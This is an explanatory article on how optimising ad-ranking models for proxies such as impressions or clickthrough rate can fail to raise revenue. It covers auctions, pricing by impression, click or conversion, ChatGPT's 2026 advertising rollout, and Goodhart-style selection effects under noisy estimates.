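# Optimising a proxy metric: how gains in impressions or clickthrough rate can fail to become revenue

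## What is measured between showing an ad and earning revenue

Companies that sell advertising online use machine-learning models to choose which ad each person gets. The companies want revenue, but the models learn mostly from which ads people clicked, because clicks come in by the million within seconds, while purchases are few and slow to arrive. Clicks then serve as a proxy metric, a quantity that a company optimises or bases decisions on in place of the result it cares about. That result, such as revenue over the coming year, is the target outcome, which some papers call the north star metric.

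Optimising for clicks instead of revenue does no harm while the two move together. Sometimes they don't, and a company launches a model that raises clicks while revenue stays flat or drops. Online shops and recommendation services have the same problem with their own proxies. Advertising is the easiest case to follow because most steps between showing an ad and earning money leave a record.

### The path of one ad

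When someone opens a shopping app, the platform has to pick a few ads from its whole stock while the page loads. Running its best model on every ad would take far too long, so it filters them in stages. Meta (2024) describes a retrieval stage that cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand, which larger models then rank. *OmniPreRank* (Kou, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages at the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, where retrieval passes on up to 16,000 ads per request. A "pre-ranking" model scores all of them quickly and keeps 2,000, then scores those more carefully and keeps 400. It has 50 milliseconds to do both. The most accurate model then scores those 400, in a stage called fine-ranking. An ad that an early model drops cannot come back later, so even the crude models affect revenue.

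The ranking models predict what this person would do with this ad, and an auction turns the predictions into a choice. The highest bid need not win. In the version that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give in *Bidding-Aware Retrieval for Multi-Stage Consistency in Online Advertising*, also from Alibaba, the platform ranks ads by

eCPM = predicted clickthrough rate × bid × 1,000

which estimates the revenue from a thousand showings ("effective cost per mille"). An advertiser who bids $1 per click for an ad with a 3% predicted chance of a click scores $30, and beats one who bids $2 for an ad with a 1% chance, who scores $20.

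Many advertisers no longer set bids by hand. They give the platform a goal, such as a certain amount of sales per dollar spent, and software calculates the bid. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this bid as the product of a tuning parameter, the predicted chance that a click leads to a purchase, and the predicted sales value. The ranking score multiplies the bid by the predicted clickthrough rate, so an error in any of the three predictions directly affects the choice of ad.

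Other platforms use other recipes. Google's *The ad auction* describes a score named Ad Rank, which combines the bid with the quality of the ad and its landing page, the context of the search and several other things. OpenAI sells ads that appear below ChatGPT's answers, and its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. (In a second-price auction the runner-up's bid, rather than the winner's own, sets what the winner pays.)

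The platform now shows the winning ad and records an impression, meaning one showing of an ad or item to one person. This count depends on a convention. Google's AdSense, which places ads on other companies' websites, counts an impression once an ad starts to download. *Google AdSense Begin-to-Render Impression Measurement Coming* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports that from 17 February 2027 AdSense will count a display ad only once it starts to render on the screen. The clickthrough rate will then rise without any change in people's behaviour, because fewer impressions are counted. According to the trade publication PPC Land, when Google tightened its counting in a similar way some years ago, it warned publishers to expect fewer impressions and a higher clickthrough rate, with no effect on their earnings.

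The clickthrough rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, so five clicks on a hundred impressions give a CTR of 5%. Typical values vary widely between formats. Benchmarks that PPC Land collected for 2026 put the average at 6.64% across Google Ads and 0.68% for ads in ChatGPT.

A click may lead to a conversion, which is the action the advertiser wants, usually a purchase or a sign-up. The conversion rate (CVR) is conversions divided by clicks. Google's *Conversion rate* instead divides by every ad interaction that Google can track to a conversion. It also lets advertisers count several conversions per interaction, so the rate can exceed 100%. CVR multiplied by the value of a conversion gives value per click, the average worth of a click to the advertiser.

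Some people see an ad, don't click, and buy anyway, which platforms call a view-through conversion. *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (Su, Bai and colleagues, 2025) includes these conversions when calculating the chance that an ad on the image-sharing site Pinterest leads to a conversion. It multiplies the CTR by the chance of converting after a click, then adds the chance of converting after an impression with no click. A model that predicts only clicks leaves out view-through conversions.

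### Who pays for what

Platforms charge advertisers per thousand impressions (CPM), per click (CPC) or per conversion (CPA). The industry adopted these pricing models in stages.

| Advertiser pays for | Price | Platform revenue from one impression |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | CPM | CPM ÷ 1,000 |
| Clicks | CPC | CTR × CPC |
| Conversions | CPA | CTR × CVR × CPA |

Under every one of them the following holds:

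revenue per impression = CTR × revenue per click

Revenue per impression equals clickthrough rate (CTR) times revenue per click, so anyone who watches CTR alone misses changes in revenue per click. If CTR rises by 10% and revenue per click falls by 10%, revenue per impression falls by 1%. Under CPM pricing at a fixed price, more clicks lower revenue per click without changing the payment, so the platform earns nothing extra until advertisers raise what they will pay.

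The second factor, revenue per click, can account for nearly all of an increase in revenue. Liu and colleagues changed Alibaba's retrieval stage to take advertisers' bids into account, and revenue per thousand impressions rose by 3.78% while CTR rose by 0.31%. This implies that revenue per click rose by about 3.5%. An engineer who measured only CTR would have missed most of the improvement.

A platform can also optimise for one event and bill for another. When advertisers in ChatGPT ask for conversions, OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* explains, the system steers ads toward people likely to convert, but advertisers still pay for clicks or impressions. Google lets advertisers pay per conversion in some cases, and *About the Display Network ad auction* gives the example of a display campaign billed only for conversions.

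### Whose revenue

Suppose an ad gets 100,000 impressions at a CTR of 1%, and the advertiser pays $2 for each of the 1,000 clicks. The platform earns $2,000. If 5% of the clicks lead to a $60 purchase, the advertiser makes 50 sales worth $3,000. If the goods cost $1,500 to supply, the advertiser loses $500 after paying for the clicks and will presumably bid less next month.

"Revenue" can mean what advertisers pay the platform or what customers pay the advertisers. Industry papers usually use the word alone to mean the platform's revenue, and use GMV (gross merchandise volume) for the value of the sales.

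The user's benefit appears in nobody's accounts. It might be a useful product found quickly, or an evening without irritating ads, and companies estimate it from traces of behaviour. At Pinterest, Su and colleagues count a click as "good" when the session after it lasts more than 30 seconds. In their live test of a new click model, CTR rose by 2.60% and the rate of good clicks by 3.52%, while the average price of a click fell by 1.34%. Advertisers gain from cheaper clicks. For the platform a lower price is, taken alone, a loss, which the extra clicks may or may not make up. (The published figures don't settle it: the price covers only ads billed by click and the CTR covers the whole platform, so multiplying the two would be a mistake.)

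### Four layers that people call "performance"

An engineer who says a new model performs better may be referring to any of four quantities. Alibaba's *OmniPreRank* reports all four together.

| Layer | What it is | In *OmniPreRank* |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The number that training pushes down | A penalty for ordering ads differently from the fine-ranking stage, plus squared error against that stage's predictions of purchase probability and order value |
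| Offline metric | A score computed on logged data before launch | gAUC, up from 0.8289 to 0.8596 for the more careful scoring round |
| A/B test metric | A result from a live experiment that assigns users at random to the old or the new system | Over seven days: revenue per thousand impressions +2.14%, return on investment +1.09%, CTR +1.34% |
| Target outcome | The business result that the rest stand for | Long-term revenue, which a seven-day test cannot measure |

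The offline score is based on AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. gAUC averages AUC over requests. Here a positive example is an ad that won the fine-ranking auction, not necessarily one that somebody clicked or bought from. The loss doesn't include clicks or sales either. Both the loss and the offline score measure agreement with a larger model, so if the larger model is wrong about an ad, the smaller one scores well by copying the mistake. This is a reasonable way to build a fast filter, and the live test went well, but the good offline score alone could not have guaranteed the revenue.

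The measurements at any two layers can diverge. For example, halving all of a model's predicted click probabilities keeps the ads in the same order, so AUC, an offline metric, does not change. But a loss that scores the probabilities themselves will usually get worse, because the model has lost its calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Any bid that the platform computes from halved purchase probabilities will also be wrong.

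Google's course page *Measuring success* gives a hypothetical example of a model that scores well offline but fails in live use. A team builds a model that predicts which customers are about to leave, with 95% prediction quality. When the team tries it on a small sample of users, revenue does not rise and more customers leave than before. One suggested explanation is that the model only identifies customers within seven days of their leaving, too late for an offer to change their minds.

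A good A/B test result can mislead too. *Optimizing things*, a 2014 blog post about recommender systems, suggests that a change could bring more users back on the second day but fewer in the second month. The revenue figure also leaves out cost. In Kou and colleagues' experiment, the version with the largest revenue gain, 2.35%, needed 54.4% more prediction machines than the old system. Alibaba deployed the version with the 2.14% gain, which needed 36.7% fewer.

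The same metric can belong to different layers at different companies. Google's course lists a 9% rise in clickthrough rate among its examples of business metrics, next to a 12% rise in revenue from recommendations, but later tells teams not to build tracking for clickthrough rates if revenue matters more.

### Why anyone uses a proxy

One difficulty with training directly on revenue is that purchases are rare. At ChatGPT's average clickthrough rate, 100,000 impressions yield 680 clicks. If one click in twenty led to a purchase, a model would have only 34 purchases from which to learn which of many thousands of ads suits which person. Live experiments have the same problem, since measuring a rare outcome takes far more users.

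Purchases can also come days after someone sees or clicks an ad. Li and colleagues published TRACE, a dataset of Alibaba ad clicks that led to at least one purchase within seven days. About 40% of the eventual sales value came immediately after the click, and the total passed 60% after one day, with the rest spread over the week. They sampled TRACE for research and warn that it does not represent Alibaba's actual business. Delays vary widely with what is on sale. In the data from the advertising company Criteo that *MTL-MHOL* (2026) uses, 54% of conversions came more than a day after the person first saw the ad, and the slowest took twelve days. For two private customers in the same paper, every conversion came within 23 hours.

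Waiting for complete records would fix the lateness at the price of training on old behaviour. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, a paper from the video company Kuaishou, put the problem in one equation:

conversion rate seen so far = final conversion rate × share of conversions that have arrived

If 2% of yesterday's clicks have converted so far, the final rate might be 4%, with half the purchases still to come, or 2.5%, with a fifth to come. Which is right cannot be determined from yesterday's data, but waiting for complete totals means training on older data. On TRACE, a model that updated on each purchase as it happened reached an AUC of 0.8165, against 0.8055 for one that waited seven days for the full total. The model that updated immediately still underestimates sales, because it treats incomplete totals as final. Refunds add a further delay, since they can only come after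 a purchase. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) defines net conversion as the chance of a purchase times the chance that the buyer does not return it.

Revenue is also noisier than clicks, because a click either happens or it doesn't, whereas sales totals vary widely. In TRACE, more than half of the clicks led to several purchases, and those clicks have a long tail of large totals, so a few big spenders can shift an average. According to *Optimizing things*, a good proxy correlates strongly with the company's ultimate value, can be tested in separate trials, gives results quickly, and has a high signal-to-noise ratio. A model's own loss does very well on the last three but correlates poorly with that value. The post advises that a more biased metric is sometimes worth using if it gives answers sooner.

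Finally, the purchase often happens on a website the platform doesn't run. The platform learns of it only if the advertiser installs a pixel, a small script that reports purchases back, or sends purchase records from its own servers. According to OpenAI's *Measure Results*, impressions and clicks refresh about every 15 minutes, while conversions can take 24 to 48 hours to appear. Some never appear, and *Understand your conversion tracking data* explains that Google adds estimates for conversions it cannot observe. Part of the conversion count an advertiser sees may therefore be a model's output.

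*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much less effective Meta campaigns would be if the platform could no longer use purchase data from advertisers' own sites to decide who gets an ad. Meta's algorithms would then have only the record of who clicks which ads, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The median cost of winning a customer who would not otherwise have bought was $38.16 with the purchase data, and the researchers estimate that it would rise 31% to $49.93 without them.

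## From charging for impressions to charging for clicks and conversions

The event a platform charges for determines which events its model has to predict and who loses money when a prediction is wrong. Suppose two advertisers would each pay $40 for a sale. Ad A has a teasing headline, so 2% of people click it, but only 0.5% of those clicks lead to a purchase. Ad B shows the product and its price, and 1% of people click it, with 3% of those clicks leading to a purchase. For simplicity, assume each advertiser pays what it bids.

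| Advertisers pay per | Bids | Platform earns from 1,000 showings of A | Platform earns from 1,000 showings of B | Who bears the cost of an impression without a click | Who bears the cost of a click without a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand impressions (CPM) | $10 each | $10 | $10 | Advertiser | Advertiser |
| Click (CPC) | $1 each | $20 | $10 | Platform | Advertiser |
| Conversion (CPA) | $40 each | $4 | $12 | Platform | Platform |

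Under CPM pricing, the platform earns $10 whichever ad it picks, so it gains by showing more ads or finding advertisers who pay more, not by predicting clicks. Under CPC pricing, an impression that nobody clicks earns nothing, so the platform trains a model to predict clicks and uses it to choose A. But B produces three times the sales per thousand impressions, and A's advertiser spends $200 on clicks for every sale.

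That advertiser is overbidding. A click on A is worth 0.5% of $40, or 20 cents, and a click on B is worth $1.20. If the advertisers bid those amounts, A earns the platform $4 and B earns it $12, exactly as under CPA pricing. So charging per click can work as well as charging per conversion if bids match what clicks are worth, and advertisers tend to lower their bids once they find out they are overbidding. Even then, a bid usually reflects the value of an average click, whereas a model that predicts conversions can distinguish users who are likely to buy from those who are likely only to click.

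Some platforms don't charge per conversion because their revenue would then depend on things they don't control, such as a slow checkout page, an out-of-stock item, or an advertiser who neglects to report sales. They would also wait days for their money. A common compromise is to choose ads by predicted conversions and charge for clicks.

### Banners, search ads and Google's formula

Websites began selling banner ads in the mid-1990s and soon settled on a price per thousand impressions, as magazines and newspapers had long done. In 1998 the search engine GoTo.com began charging advertisers per click and put the highest bidder at the top of the page. But an advertiser could win the top position on a popular search by bidding high for an ad that hardly anyone clicked, and the search engine would earn almost nothing from it.

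Google first sold search ads by impression, in 2000. In 2002 it introduced ads priced by the click and ranked them by bid times clickthrough rate (CTR), the rule behind the eCPM formula in the previous section. From then on, a more accurate estimate of CTR was worth money to the platform even if nobody knew what happened after the click.

### ChatGPT's ads in 2026

OpenAI went through much the same sequence in nine months. The steps look familiar partly because the ad systems in AI assistants are, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes them, adaptations of conventional advertising infrastructure, with its impressions, clicks and campaigns.

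On 9 February OpenAI began showing ads to adults in the United States who used ChatGPT's free tier or the cheap Go tier. PPC Land (2026) reports that advertisers paid about $60 per thousand impressions and had to commit at least $200,000. There was no live auction. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and ad interactions, and showed the most relevant ad first if several advertisers qualified. Because every impression had roughly the same price, the choice of ad hardly affected OpenAI's immediate revenue, although repeatedly showing irrelevant ads would presumably have driven advertisers away later.

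Starting with impressions let OpenAI sign up big brands quickly without first building a way to track clicks, as Quartz points out. But advertisers who buy on results, who account for most digital ad spending, stayed away, and those who did buy struggled to find out whether the ads worked. In March two agency executives told The Information that they could not prove the ads had produced any measurable business outcome, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *First ChatGPT Ads Share Little Data To Advertisers* (2026). Buyers were placing orders by phone, spreadsheet and email. "Post-click is easy. Post-view at $60 CPM is hard," the marketing consultant Robert Webster told the trade publication Digiday, meaning that an advertiser can follow people who click but can't easily show that merely seeing an ad had any effect.

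By 17 April many buyers were paying much less than $60. In Digiday's *‘Everything is coming down’*, the agency Jellyfish said $60 was still the base rate but that it was seeing averages closer to $45, and an executive who bought through the ad-technology company Criteo reported $25 to $35. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* (2026) mentions a leaked sales presentation from another reseller, StackAdapt, that offered $15 as early as 27 March.

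The lower quotes don't establish that advertisers had found the impressions to be worth less than half of what OpenAI was asking. Buyers negotiated their prices, so a few quotes from different buyers don't reliably show how the price changed over time. OpenAI had also cut the minimum commitment to $50,000, which let in advertisers with less to spend. New ad platforms also often start with high prices. Digiday notes that Netflix charged about $55 to $65 per thousand impressions in 2022 and $20 to $30 within a year, as it gained more ad space to sell.

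ChatGPT's ad space also grew, though mostly later. In February the search-advertising firm Adthena found ads on 0.8% of about 500 prompts, and in late March fewer than 20% of users saw an ad on a given day. By early July ads appeared on about half of replies in the United States and Australia, according to AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026). Adthena's later count, reported by PPC Land, was lower, at 24% of US queries. Growth after April could have lowered April's prices only if buyers expected it. Not everyone agreed that prices had fallen. AdExchanger's *How ChatGPT Justifies Its CPMs; Is “Chatbot Ads” Its Own Specialty?* (2026) still put them at about $60 on 28 August, with advertisers pushing back. Perhaps the list price stayed the same while buyers who used a reseller or had some bargaining power paid less.

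OpenAI started selling ads by the click in mid-April. The Information reported the change on 15 April, and screenshots of the company's ad-buying tool showed bids of $3 to $5 per click. The Next Web attributes the move to the falling price of impressions. That may be part of the reason, but charging by the click would have made sense anyway, because it was the way to reach advertisers who had chosen not to buy ads.

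OpenAI made the official announcement on 5 May in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), which describes impression pricing as a preliminary way to learn about demand and delivery. In the same post, OpenAI promotes two tools for reporting purchases back to the company and looks forward to ad systems that are "accountable to real outcomes rather than impressions alone".

### When clicks earn more than impressions

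A platform earns the same from either kind of pricing when

break-even CTR = CPM ÷ (1,000 × price per click)

At $3 a click, a $25 CPM corresponds to a CTR of 0.83%, and a $60 CPM to 2%. At $5 a click, the same CPMs correspond to CTRs of 0.5% and 1.2%.

At ChatGPT's average CTR of 0.68%, OpenAI would earn $20.40 per thousand impressions from April's lowest click bid, $3, and $34 from the highest, $5. The lowest bid would therefore earn less than the reduced impression price of $25, and the highest would earn far less than $60. At the same CTR, advertisers who paid $25 per thousand impressions were already paying $3.68 per click, which is close to the April bids, while those who paid $60 were paying $8.82.

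A campaign can have a much higher CTR than average and still fail. SE Ranking, which sells tools for search marketing, got 1,263 clicks from about 97,000 impressions, a CTR of 1.30%, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. At $3 a click, OpenAI would earn $39 per thousand impressions, well above the $25 CPM. But very few of the people who clicked signed up, and SE Ranking didn't think the results justified continuing. It suspected that the ads were reaching the wrong people, because its best customers use AI heavily and so are likely to pay for a ChatGPT plan without ads.

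### Optimising for conversions, billing for clicks

In early August OpenAI introduced conversion-optimised campaigns, which at first charged only for clicks. According to its help page *Billing & Payment*, OpenAI does not bill per conversion, and getting fewer conversions than expected is not in itself grounds for a refund.

The model now predicts conversions, as in the CPA row of the table above, but advertisers pay per click, as in the CPC row. If the model wrongly predicts that someone will buy, OpenAI still collects the price of the click and the advertiser bears the loss. OpenAI has a reason to predict conversions well, because disappointed advertisers spend less, but that affects its revenue slowly.

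Advertisers also began letting automated systems set their bids. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups* that by 21 August OpenAI had preselected automated bidding for eligible new ad groups. This option did not guarantee a cost per click or per conversion, so advertisers who wanted a firm ceiling had to choose manual bidding.

*OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options* (Schwartz, 2026), which draws on the company's email to advertisers, reports that OpenAI introduced cost targets on 9 November. An advertiser now sets the average amount it would like to pay for a click or a conversion, and the software bids above or below a click target in individual auctions. OpenAI will retire the old maximum bids on 1 January 2027. A maximum bid caps what one overoptimistic prediction can cost an advertiser, but with a target the software can overpay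 for a click and try to make up the difference on others.

An advertiser who sets a target cost per conversion still pays for every click, even if none leads to a conversion. Under CPA pricing, that advertiser would pay nothing. OpenAI warns that strict targets or poor conversion records can leave part of a budget unspent. This gives advertisers some protection, but only to the extent that the software detects that conversions aren't coming.

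### What the clicks were worth to shops

In October 2026, business school researchers Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze released a working paper, *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, that estimates what ChatGPT's ads bring in for online shops. It uses visit and sales records from 387 websites that advertised on ChatGPT, 102 of which had complete revenue data.

In US traffic, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 on average and a visit from a Google search ad $2.45, according to Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026). ChatGPT visitors bought far less often, with a conversion rate of 0.37% compared with 1.17% for Google. Those who did buy seem to have spent at least as much, since dividing revenue per visit by conversion rate gives roughly $240 per purchase for ChatGPT and $209 for Google.

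Kaiser and Schulze then calculated what a ChatGPT click should cost. Google search ads returned $3.40 in sales per advertising dollar. A ChatGPT visit was worth $0.89 in sales, so a click would have to cost $0.26 to match that return. The largest publicly known ChatGPT account paid $1.72 per click, which returns $0.52 in sales per advertising dollar, before the cost of the goods. At that price and a 0.37% conversion rate, a shop spends about $465 on clicks to make one sale of about $240.

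The same figures give a rough value for an impression. With 6.8 clicks per thousand impressions and $0.26 per click, a thousand ChatGPT impressions are worth about $1.77 to a shop that wants Google's rate of return. Digiday's price list for other platforms starts at $3.02, for TikTok. (This mixes an average CTR for all ChatGPT ads with a click value for online shops only, and it leaves out view-through conversions.)

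The $1.72 click price comes from a single account, and other advertisers may pay much more. Osmundson (2026), in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads*, found click prices between $3 and $22 in September, and at $3 the return drops to 30 cents on the dollar. The $0.89 in revenue per click is also uncertain, because 82% of the 102 advertisers recorded no purchases. All the revenue came from about 18 shops, so a few large orders could have moved the average. A shop with no sales hasn't necessarily run a bad campaign, since at a conversion rate of 0.37% it takes about 270 clicks to expect one sale. The comparison may also make Google's ads look more effective than they are, because some people who click a search ad were already looking for that shop.

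Still, it would take a lot of error to account for a gap this large, and the gap contradicts what advertisers had reason to expect. In February, Criteo's data from 500 US retailers showed that visitors from AI chatbots converted at about 1.5 times the rate of visitors from other referral sources, which was one argument for paying ChatGPT's high prices. But visitors who follow an unpaid recommendation differ from those who click an ad below the answer. *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's* (von Hoffman, 2026) reports that unpaid ChatGPT visits converted at 2.21% before the ads arrived. That is about six times the rate for paid visits, though the factor is approximate because the two rates come from different sets of shops.

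### Whether ads cost ChatGPT its unpaid clicks

Kaiser and Schulze also asked whether the ads made ChatGPT less useful. They had something close to an experiment because OpenAI introduced ads country by country: the United States in February, Australia, Canada and New Zealand in April, Britain, Japan and South Korea in June, and Brazil and Mexico in August. The European Union had none until 24 August, two days after the data end, so it could serve as the control group. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the researchers compared unpaid visits from ChatGPT with unpaid visits from Google search at 1,898 online shops over 60 weeks. They compared the visits week by week, within the same shop, country and type of device. A holiday or a big sale affects both kinds of visit, so its effect largely cancels out.

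Unpaid ChatGPT visits fell by an estimated 5.9% in the first 13 weeks after ads arrived, according to Everything-PR's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026). The 95% interval runs from a fall of 12.6% to a rise of 1.2%, so the data are also compatible with no fall. ChatGPT was growing faster in North America than in Europe during those weeks, and allowing for that raises the estimated fall to between 7.2% and 8.4%. Together, these estimates give the headline figure of 6 to 8%. The visitors who still came bought about as often as before.

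Unpaid visits to shops are themselves an imperfect proxy for how much people value ChatGPT. Someone who clicks an ad instead of the unpaid link above it lowers the count without having lost any trust in the answers. A modest drop in unpaid visits could easily occur even if, as OpenAI reported in March, ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust.

Meanwhile, OpenAI said its own ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. New Street Research estimated that the number of advertisers rose from about 20,000 at the end of August to about 60,000 by early October. New advertisers can keep revenue growing for some time even if most of them lose money on the clicks. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that a free user brings in about $1 a year from ads and costs about $5 to serve. Schulze thinks working the ads more closely into ChatGPT's answers could make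 the ads more effective but might also make people trust the answers less.

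## How a model can raise clicks and lower revenue

A model that maximises clicks can pick the wrong ad even if all its predictions are correct. Suppose ad A has a clickthrough rate (CTR) of 2% and a conversion rate (CVR) of 1%, ad B has a CTR of 1% and a CVR of 4%, and each sale is worth $50 to the advertiser.

| Per 1,000 impressions | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20 | 10 |
| Sales | 0.2 | 0.4 |
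| Value of the sales | $10 | $20 |
| Value per click | $0.50 | $2 |
| Platform revenue if both advertisers bid $1 a click | $20 | $10 |
| Platform revenue if each bids its value per click | $10 | $20 |

A CTR model picks A, although B produces twice the sales value. At first, both advertisers bid $1, and A brings the platform twice as much revenue as B. Then the advertisers adjust their bids to what a click is worth, as in the previous section. A's advertiser cuts its bid to 50 cents, and B's advertiser raises its bid to $2 to win more impressions. Now B brings in twice as much as A. The order reverses only because both advertisers change their bids. If only A's advertiser cut its bid, each ad would earn the platform $10, and if only B's advertiser raised its bid, each would earn $20.

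Suppose the platform's old system split impressions evenly between the two ads, and a new model gives them all to A. CTR rises by a third, from 1.5% to 2%. In the first days, revenue per thousand impressions also rises by a third, from $15 to $20. After the bids settle, the new model earns $10, a third less than the $15 the old system would still earn.

A platform that ranks ads by bid times predicted CTR avoids this loss, because B's score overtakes A's as the bids change. Platforms lose revenue this way when they choose ads by CTR alone, or use CTR alone to decide which model to launch.

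The example has one ad slot, no other advertisers, exact predictions, and the same rates for every user. It also assumes that the ads caused all the sales, and that advertisers bid the full amount a click is worth to them and pay what they bid. The last assumption is the least realistic. *Revenue Analysis of a Family of Ranking Rules for Keyword Auctions* (Lahaie and Pennock, 2007) describes search auctions in which an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place. With both bids at $1, A would win and pay 50 cents a click, because its CTR is twice B's and it can match B's score with half the bid. Once the bids settled, B would win and pay $1. The platform would earn $10 per thousand impressions either way, since the runner-up sets the price. With many advertisers, the runner-up is usually close behind the winner, so the table is a better guide.

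### When a higher clickthrough rate means lower revenue

Revenue per impression is CTR times revenue per click, and once bids have settled in the example, revenue per click equals value per click. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so across any pool of ads

Cov(log CTR, log revenue) = Var(log CTR) + Cov(log CTR, log value per click)

where "revenue" means revenue per impression. The left side is positive if ads with higher CTRs tend to earn more, and negative if they tend to earn less. The variance on the right can't be negative, and it reflects the fact that more clicks bring more revenue if all clicks are worth the same. The sign flips when

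Cov(log CTR, log value per click) < −Var(log CTR)

which means that an ad with a 1% higher CTR tends to have a value per click more than 1% lower. This can only happen if value per click varies more between ads than CTR does, in logarithms, because a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations.

In the example, A's CTR is twice B's and its value per click is a quarter of B's. With natural logarithms and equal weight on each ad, the variance of log CTR is 0.12 and its covariance with log value per click is −0.24. The total is −0.12, so the ad with the higher CTR earns less per impression. While both advertisers were bidding $1, revenue per click was the same for both ads, so the covariance was zero and the total was +0.12. This is why the proxy looked right.

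A gain in CTR can also overstate the gain in revenue when both rise. If value per click falls by 0.5% for each 1% increase in CTR, a 10% gain in CTR raises revenue by only about 5%.

The condition doesn't always hold in practice, and the sign of the covariance varies. Lahaie and Pennock estimated what clicks were worth to the advertisers bidding on one popular Yahoo search term. Value per click and CTR were positively correlated, at about 0.4, so ads that drew more clicks also tended to draw more valuable ones. Even so, in simulations based on that data, ranking ads by bid alone earned 25% more than ranking by bid times CTR, although the ads drew 17% fewer clicks. It earned more because, when CTR counts in the score, a winner with a high CTR can pay much less than the next advertiser's bid, as A did above. Ranking by bid alone also reduced the total value of the clicks to advertisers and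 platform together by 9%, which could drive advertisers away. A compromise that gave CTR less weight raised revenue by 11% and kept the losses in clicks and total value within 5%.

*Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2014) gives figures for nine campaigns that a Chinese ad-buying company ran in 2013. The highest CTR, 0.444%, was about 15 times the lowest, but the most expensive impressions cost only about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest. Putting the nine campaigns into the formula, with price per click in place of value per click, gives 0.53 − 0.61 = −0.07 after rounding. So the websites selling the impressions earned slightly less from the campaigns with higher CTRs. This is weak evidence about what clicks were worth, because the company paid by the impression, and when the price of an impression barely changes, the price per click has to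 fall as CTR rises.

Clicks and conversions can also be fairly well aligned. *Conversion-Based Dynamic-Creative-Optimization in Native Advertising* (2022) describes a system at Yahoo that assembles ads from interchangeable images and headlines. When the system optimised the combinations for conversions, CTR was only 0.92% lower than when it optimised them for clicks, and still 1.69% higher than with random combinations. A few ads with high conversion rates dominated the test.

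The relationship between CTR and sales may change during a single campaign. In the search-advertising data analysed in *How Search Engine Advertising Affects Sales over Time* (2020), a higher CTR went with more sales early in the campaign, but the effect shrank and had turned negative by the end. One suggested reason is that some searchers knew the advertiser by then and bought more when they did click.

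### Why the highest score is usually too high

Real platforms rank ads by estimates, and an ad can score highly because it is good or because the model has overestimated it. Fan, Si and Zhang (2022), in *Calibration Matters*, give an example with two ads that both have a true CTR of 50%. For each ad the model predicts either 60% or 40%, with equal probability, so it is right on average. The platform shows the ad with the higher prediction. Three times out of four at least one ad gets 60%, so the average prediction for the winner is 55%, although its true CTR is still 50%. With ten ads, the winner's prediction would almost always be 60%.

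On a large set of real advertising data, Fan and colleagues found that the average prediction for the selected ads was consistently more than 3% off. A company that bases its bids on such predictions will overpay. The problem is worse for new kinds of ads, because the training data contains only ads that earlier models selected for display.

In general, suppose that

proxy = value + error

where the value and the error both follow normal distributions (bell curves). If the two are independent, the share of an item's apparent advantage that is real is, on average,

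Var(value) ÷ (Var(value) + Var(error))

With equal variances, half the advantage is real. If the average ad earns $10 per thousand impressions and one ad has a score of $16, its expected revenue is $13. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a version of the formula for errors that are correlated with value:

(Var(value) + Cov) ÷ (Var(value) + Var(error) + 2 Cov)

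When the variances are equal the covariance cancels out, and the answer is still a half.

The platform should still show the $16 ad if all the scores are equally reliable, since no other ad has a higher expected value. It should just expect less revenue than the score suggests. If some scores are less reliable than others, though, the highest one may not be the best choice. Say a new ad got 3 clicks from its first 100 impressions, an established ad has a steady CTR of 2%, and the average ad's CTR is 1%. Lahaie and McAfee, in *A Bayesian Approach to Efficient Ranking in Sponsored Search*, show how to combine an ad's own record with the average. If the average counts for as much as 300 impressions of evidence, the new ad's estimate becomes

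¼ × 3% + ¾ × 1% = 1.5%

and the established ad wins at equal bids. Lahaie and McAfee also study a simpler correction, which raises the estimated CTR to a power below one before multiplying it by the bid, so that CTR counts for less. In Yahoo's search logs from June 2010, powers well below one looked best even for search terms with plenty of data.

Normally distributed errors are fairly harmless because very large ones are extremely rare, so an ad with a very high score probably has both a high value and an error that raised its score. When errors are heavy-tailed, huge ones are uncommon but not extremely rare. A very high score is then most likely the result of a single huge error, and it provides almost no information about the ad's value.

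*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calculates that when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, stricter selection first raises the average value of the chosen items, then lowers it to what picking at random would give. The paper estimates that with errors like these, a proxy whose correlation with value is 0.99 can do harm when it is used to select less than the top 14% of items. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995, and an auction that shows one ad out of 400 selects only the top 0.25%.

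Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved more generally in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of value and have much heavier tails than value does, items with higher and higher scores end up, on average, no better than the average item. If the errors have light enough tails and value has no upper limit, the average value of the chosen items keeps growing as scores rise.

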